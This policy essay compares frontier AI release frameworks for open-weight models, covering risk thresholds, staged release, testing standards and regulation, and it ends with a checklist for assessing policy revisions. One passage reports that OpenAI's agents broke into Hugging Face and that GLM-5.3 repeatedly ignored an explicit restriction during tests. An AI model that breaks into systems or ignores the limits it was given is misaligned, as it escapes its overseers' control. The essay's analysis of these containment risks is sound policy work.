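Meta's policy has become more specific about open releases. In February 2025, Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* announced a framework covering cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and argued that open-source AI was essential to American leadership. A few months later, *Beyond the Binary* criticised Meta for publishing its most advanced models without a public assessment against that framework, although the framework had not promised one.

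The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control as a third area of risk. Meta now promises a "preparedness report" for every frontier release, open or closed, and an update when a closed model becomes an open one. It says the report will appear "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". Under that wording, Meta could publish the report and the weights on the same day, which would leave outsiders no time to object before the release.

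Meta rates a model "High" if deploying it could "substantially contribute to any threat scenario associated with a catastrophic outcome". It may deploy such a model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to the "Moderate" level. Filters might reduce the risk enough for a closed service. An open release would need safeguards that are built into the weights and hard to remove, and the evidence that these work is poor, except for filtering biology training data. If Meta applies the rule strictly, it will keep nearly every High model closed.

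A rival's release should have little effect on Meta's thresholds. Meta includes only outcomes that are "net new", meaning nobody could achieve them with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. Its cyber scenarios likewise compare an attack's cost with what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". This baseline excludes modern AI, so it does not rise when a competitor publishes a stronger model.

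In the 2025 version that Anterola and colleagues compared with OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale", so the result depends on the baseline used to measure the added harm. If that baseline moves with each release, a competitor's model could raise it enough to put Google DeepMind's model below the threshold, even if the policy stays the same.

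| Developer | Central wording or rule | What would trigger it | Likely effect of a rival's open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "we may adjust our requirements" | A rival's high-risk system with weaker safeguards | Could loosen safeguards, under four conditions |
| Anthropic | No pause without a significant lead | Inadequate safeguards while a competitor is close | Makes a pause less likely if it narrows the lead |
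| Google DeepMind | Added expected harm "at severe scale" | An estimate of the harm a model adds | Depends on the baseline |
| Meta | "substantially contribute to any threat scenario" | Tests of the model before safeguards | Little, because the baseline excludes modern AI |

### A framework written for open weights

These company policies were mostly designed for models that stay on the developer's machines. The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 is designed for open models. It adapts a general framework that Concordia AI had written with the Shanghai AI Lab, replacing the rules that work only while a developer controls access. Tse and colleagues apply it only to those near the frontier in areas such as cyber and biology, to avoid placing the same burden on small or specialised models.

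The framework takes its "red lines", outcomes that nobody should accept, and "yellow lines", early warnings of them, from the older document. To decide how large a safety margin an open model needs, an assessor considers four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, and what oversight exists there.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including malicious users, training flaws and operators' mistakes.
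- **Enabling capability:** what a well-resourced actor could get out of the model after modifying it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it, for instance through fast software updates or screening of DNA orders.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together outpace the fourth. Tse and colleagues recommend one overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension. A single judgement can account for interactions between the dimensions, such as a dangerous ability that only a few groups can use, but it is hard for an outsider to repeat.

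### Why an open model should cross a threshold sooner

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one. More kinds of people can use and alter an open model, and nobody can enforce oversight everywhere it runs. A closed model's provider can reduce the risk with filters and account bans, so it can tolerate a more capable model.

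They do not say how much lower the threshold should be, but the expected-harm sum offers a way to calculate it. If an open release may cause no more expected harm than a closed one, and each successful attack does the same damage, then:

**Open limit = closed limit × (attempts on the service ÷ attempts after publication) × share that gets past the service's safeguards ÷ gain from further training**

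The closed and open limits are both success rates for the model without safeguards. Suppose a developer accepts a closed model that succeeds at a harmful task 40% of the time. Attackers would make 20 attempts a year with the service and 30 with published weights. The service's safeguards would let through half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, and further training of the published weights would raise the model's success rate by a quarter. The open limit is then 40% × (20 ÷ 30) × 0.5 ÷ 1.25, or about 11%. If publication doubled the number of attempts and the service's safeguards let through only a tenth, the limit would be 1.6%.

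"Lower" could therefore mean about a quarter of the closed limit or a twenty-fifth of it, depending on numbers that few developers publish. The better a company's filters are, the further its open limit must fall below its closed limit, because the closed limit already includes the filters' effect. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. If so, a fixed reduction for open models would become too small as models grow.

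An assessor can also count the same danger twice. The last term in the formula allows for what an attacker might gain by training the model after release. If the testers have already fine-tuned the model as an attacker would, their score includes that gain, and the assessor should leave the term out. In the first example, the limit for the fine-tuned model is about 13%.

OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss shows the effect of a lower threshold for open models. OpenAI found the fine-tuned model slightly weaker in biology than o3, which it had judged to be below "High". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* puts the gap at 1.2 percentage points on tests of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The rule proposed by Tse and colleagues sets a lower limit for open models, so scoring just below an acceptable closed model is not enough. OpenAI's fine-tuning accounted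 for the gain from further training, but not for the extra attempts or the missing filters. The release may still have been acceptable under this rule, but OpenAI would have needed to show that o3 was well below the threshold.

### Three zones and staged release

The framework's three zones connect the judgement to a decision:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer may do | If the classification proves wrong |
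|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is acceptable even for versions others have altered | Publish the weights, with documentation | Copies remain in circulation |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosts | Release in stages, vet users, or offer a service first | The developer can still stop before full publication |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release | If the weights are already out, others have to limit the harm |

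A model qualifies for the green zone only if its developer shows that the risk stays acceptable after somebody removes the refusals, so one that is safe only because it refuses harmful requests does not qualify.

The yellow zone is the hardest to adapt to open weights because its safeguards in the older framework all depend on the provider, which checks users' identities, limits what goes in and out of the service, and oversees where people use the model. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend intermediate forms of access, such as downloads for approved users. They cite GLM-5.3, which was tested by vetted security partners before Z.ai published the weights, but they do not assign the model to a zone.

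A yellow-zone model does not become less capable with time, so it can become fit for full release only if tests show that the risk was lower than feared, defenders reduce the risk (for example, by installing software fixes), or the developer changes the weights. Otherwise, staged release only postpones the risk. A rule on staged release should therefore specify who gets access at each stage, what evidence the developer must collect, and which results would stop the next stage.

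The length of a stage affects what anyone can learn from it. If testers with early access discover serious problems at a steady rate, then:

**Chance of finding a given problem during the stage = 1 − e^(−length of the stage ÷ average time to find it)**

Suppose such a problem takes 60 days to find on average. Testers then have a 21% chance of finding it in a two-week stage and a 78% chance in a 90-day stage. More testers would shorten the average time, so a developer in a hurry could admit a larger group instead of extending the stage. The developer also has to act on what the testers find. British and American government testers published their assessment of Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the model's weights, but they had no power to delay the release.

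Meta's policy also has the beginnings of a staged rule. It distinguishes internal, limited and controlled deployment from closed and open release. If a more capable model is likely to be more dangerous than earlier ones, Meta promises to do a preliminary assessment before trying it on a small percentage of a product's users. But the policy doesn't require Meta to offer a model as a closed service before releasing it openly, so a model could in principle go straight from internal use to public download.

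### Weak points of the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The lack of numerical thresholds is the most serious problem. Two careful assessors could apply the four dimensions to GLM-5.3 and place it in different zones without either breaking a rule. Numbers for rare disasters would be uncertain, and Tse and colleagues admit they have not resolved every tension between openness and safety. They could still have required each developer to publish its own limit before testing. A developer that chose a limit of 11% in advance would find it harder to justify accepting a result of 15%.

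Z.ai also has a direct interest in the rules. Three of the eight named contributors work for the company, which publishes frontier open weights, and the framework presents its GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice. The advice that developers should often ask which release channel to use, rather than whether to release, suits its business. Still, some of the framework's demands are inconvenient for Z.ai, such as testing under adversarial fine-tuning before every frontier release and giving auditors full access to the weights. A developer is also more likely to follow rules it helped write. An assessor can judge Z.ai's sincerity by whether it publishes those tests for its next model.

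Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But they keep the older framework's red lines for it, so a developer could cross one without any guidance from the framework on how to assess the risk. Meta includes loss of control as a full category but agrees with part of their reasoning, since it considers such failures about equally likely however a model is deployed.

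Even if open and closed models were equally likely to escape human control, the risks would differ because open models are harder to contain. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could contain them and pause its own training. It could not have done the same for copies running on other people's servers. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored an explicit restriction during tests, although this is far from evidence that it would resist human control. The omission may be reasonable for today's open models, but it needs review each time a more autonomous one is released.

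Societal resilience also complicates thresholds. Tse and colleagues write that the same capability could be above or below the threshold depending on how resilient "the receiving society" is, but open weights have no single receiving society. Even if a country with good cyber defences considers a model acceptable, people can still use it against hospitals in a country without them. For open weights, the assessor should look at the least resilient places within an attacker's reach.

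### Testing standards for open-weight models

Paskov and colleagues at RAND have proposed four criteria for testing open-weight models. They call for "proportional evaluation" because developers designed most current practices for closed models, and these practices miss risks specific to open weights. Only one of the 37 open-weight model families they reviewed met all four criteria.

If a government made these criteria compulsory at once, it would therefore stop almost every such release until the developer did more testing. This is a reason to phase in the requirement, starting with models near the frontier. It is also good evidence that voluntary practice falls well short of what researchers recommend.

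Altered copies are much harder to cover. Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules, and that tampering tests on thousands of models would require a lot of computation. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $170 at assumed rental prices, so running it on all 170,000 models derived from Qwen would cost about $29 million. On Hugging Face, 86% of models have fewer than 200 downloads. If the same share applies to Qwen's derivatives, testing only the rest would cost about $4 million. This estimate is rough because larger models cost more to test. A platform could reasonably begin with popular copies and those advertised as lacking safeguards.

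### European, American and Chinese rules

The EU applies its strictest rules to open models as well as closed ones. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the AI Act and its Code of Practice, the provider of an openly licensed model with systemic risk must evaluate it, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and protect it against cyber attacks. The Act is binding, and the Code is a voluntary way to comply with it.

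Two of these duties become much less useful once the weights are public. There is no longer any point in protecting the weights from theft, and the developer cannot see some of the incidents it is supposed to track. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the Code acknowledges the monitoring problem and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to those who build on the model. The most useful European duties for open weights are therefore those that apply before publication. These duties may not apply to a model below the compute threshold, as R1 appears to be, unless the EU designates it on other grounds.

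European rules also make anyone who modifies a model its legal "provider" if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This is sensible for a company that retrains an open model and sells the result, but much less effective against an anonymous user who removes the refusals and uploads a copy. Tse and colleagues regard responsibility for harmful modifications as unsettled.

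*Beyond the Binary* found in July 2025 that the United States had no enforceable federal framework specifically for open weights. President Biden's 2023 order had introduced safety standards and reporting duties for developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. That left voluntary guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency, which could apply to open models.

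Government reviews include open-weight models. CAISI, for example, has tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Testers depend less on a foreign developer's cooperation when a model is open, because they can download it themselves. These reviews inform the public but don't bind the developer. California's SB 53 imposes duties on developers, but only above its compute threshold.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* describes them as concerned mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with dangerous new capabilities. More recently, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has asked developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses, and tell users about the risks of a downloaded model. These steps would help careful users but, like licences, would not stop someone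 who intends to break the rules. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes.

### What export controls can and cannot do

American export controls restrict access to advanced chips, so they affect the training of future models. They cannot recall existing weights or stop a criminal in the United States from downloading a Chinese model. Controls on the model files would not help after publication, because the files are already available abroad.

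Chip controls work best against large training runs. DeepSeek's cluster needed 55 days to train V3, but the reasoning training that turned V3 into R1 would have taken the same cluster only three days. Once a developer has a strong base model, it can improve that model a great deal with little additional hardware. Distillation needs even less computation, although developers of closed models can make it harder by detecting customers who collect outputs in bulk.

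Export controls could still give defenders more time. Tom's Hardware forecast that Chinese models might fall nine months behind. In the earlier example, a manufacturer of network equipment needed 255 days to find a flaw, fix it and update most customers. A nine-month lag would leave it about 19 days to spare, while a four-month lag would leave its customers exposed for more than four months. The forecast is uncertain, and the benefit depends on defenders having access to the strongest closed models. Export controls also do nothing about open models from American developers, who can buy the chips freely.

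### The dispute over prohibition and mandatory testing

The July 2026 letter from more than 70 companies opposed a prohibition on open weights, and the investigation at Hugging Face gives some support to its argument about defenders. A ban by one country would also be easy to avoid. Most of the strongest recent open models came from China, so an American ban on publishing would remove few of the models that attackers now prefer. An attempt to ban downloads would mostly affect hospitals, universities and companies that obey the law.

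Dario Amodei's reply disputed a different part of the case, the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. The evidence so far is mixed. Researchers have used open weights to show that data filtering holds up under further training, but also to show how quickly most safeguards fail. This research has done more to explain the problem than to solve it. Several signatories publish open models or sell the chips that run them, so they, like Anthropic, have a commercial interest in the outcome.

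Both sides would find testing easier to discuss than prohibition. Anthropic wants governments to test models such as GLM-5.3 independently. *Beyond the Binary* goes further and proposes that developers openly release a model only when they have credible evidence that its risks can be managed. That would reverse NTIA's 2024 approach, which left developers free to publish while the government watched for problems.

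Whether developers must prove safety or regulators must prove danger matters most when the evidence is weak, as it usually is. A model that nobody has tested properly stays closed under the first rule but is published under the second. Because publication is irreversible, there is a good case for putting the burden on developers of models near the frontier, but the case is weak for smaller models that add nothing to what people can already download. A size limit would separate the two groups only crudely, but it would leave most users unaffected, since few people download the largest models.

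Mandatory testing may favour large companies. A small developer could not easily afford malicious fine-tuning on the scale of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. If every frontier release required testing on that scale, only rich firms might be able to publish strong open models. Governments could reduce this problem by running the tests themselves or paying independent laboratories to do so. They would also have to set a deadline for results, because without one a test could delay a release indefinitely.

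The harm from too much caution is hard to estimate as well. GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, but *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of what open-weight models specifically contribute to the economy. People who demand quantitative proof of danger before restricting a release should acknowledge that the benefits have not been measured well either.

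A country that requires testing would have limited power over foreign developers. The requirement could still be worthwhile, because defenders can learn from published results what to prepare for, and hosting companies would have a reason to refuse a dangerous model. Preventing the release would require cooperation from the country where the developer works.

### A checklist for judging a revision

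An assessor who reads a new version of a release policy can work through these checks:

1. **Compare the old and new texts line by line.** Companies tend to announce what they have added. The important change may be a deletion, like Anthropic's pledge to pause.
2. **Identify what prompted the change.** New test results or an incident can justify a revision in either direction. A competitor's release justifies a looser rule only if the developer shows that its own safeguards now prevent less harm.
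3. **Write down the baseline and its date.** If the policy mentions "added" or "marginal" risk, check whether a rival's next release would change the result.
4. **Apply both versions to a known model.** GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss are useful cases because outsiders know a good deal about them. If the new text gives no clear answer, it leaves the decision to whoever applies it.
5. **Remove every safeguard that needs a provider.** For an open release, recalculate the risk without filters, monitoring and account bans, and credit trained safeguards only if they have survived attacks by other teams.
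6. **Look for a result that would stop the release.** A staged plan needs a named test, a limit set in advance, and enough time between stages to act on the findings.
7. **Find out who can grant an exception.** The policy should name that person or body and require the developer to publish the reasons before the weights.
8. **Check what the authors were about to release.** A company that loosens a threshold shortly before a model would have crossed it should have to show evidence that it did not have when it set the old one.
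9. **Ask what happens if the revision is a mistake.** A developer can restore a stricter rule for its next model, but it cannot withdraw weights that it published under the looser one.
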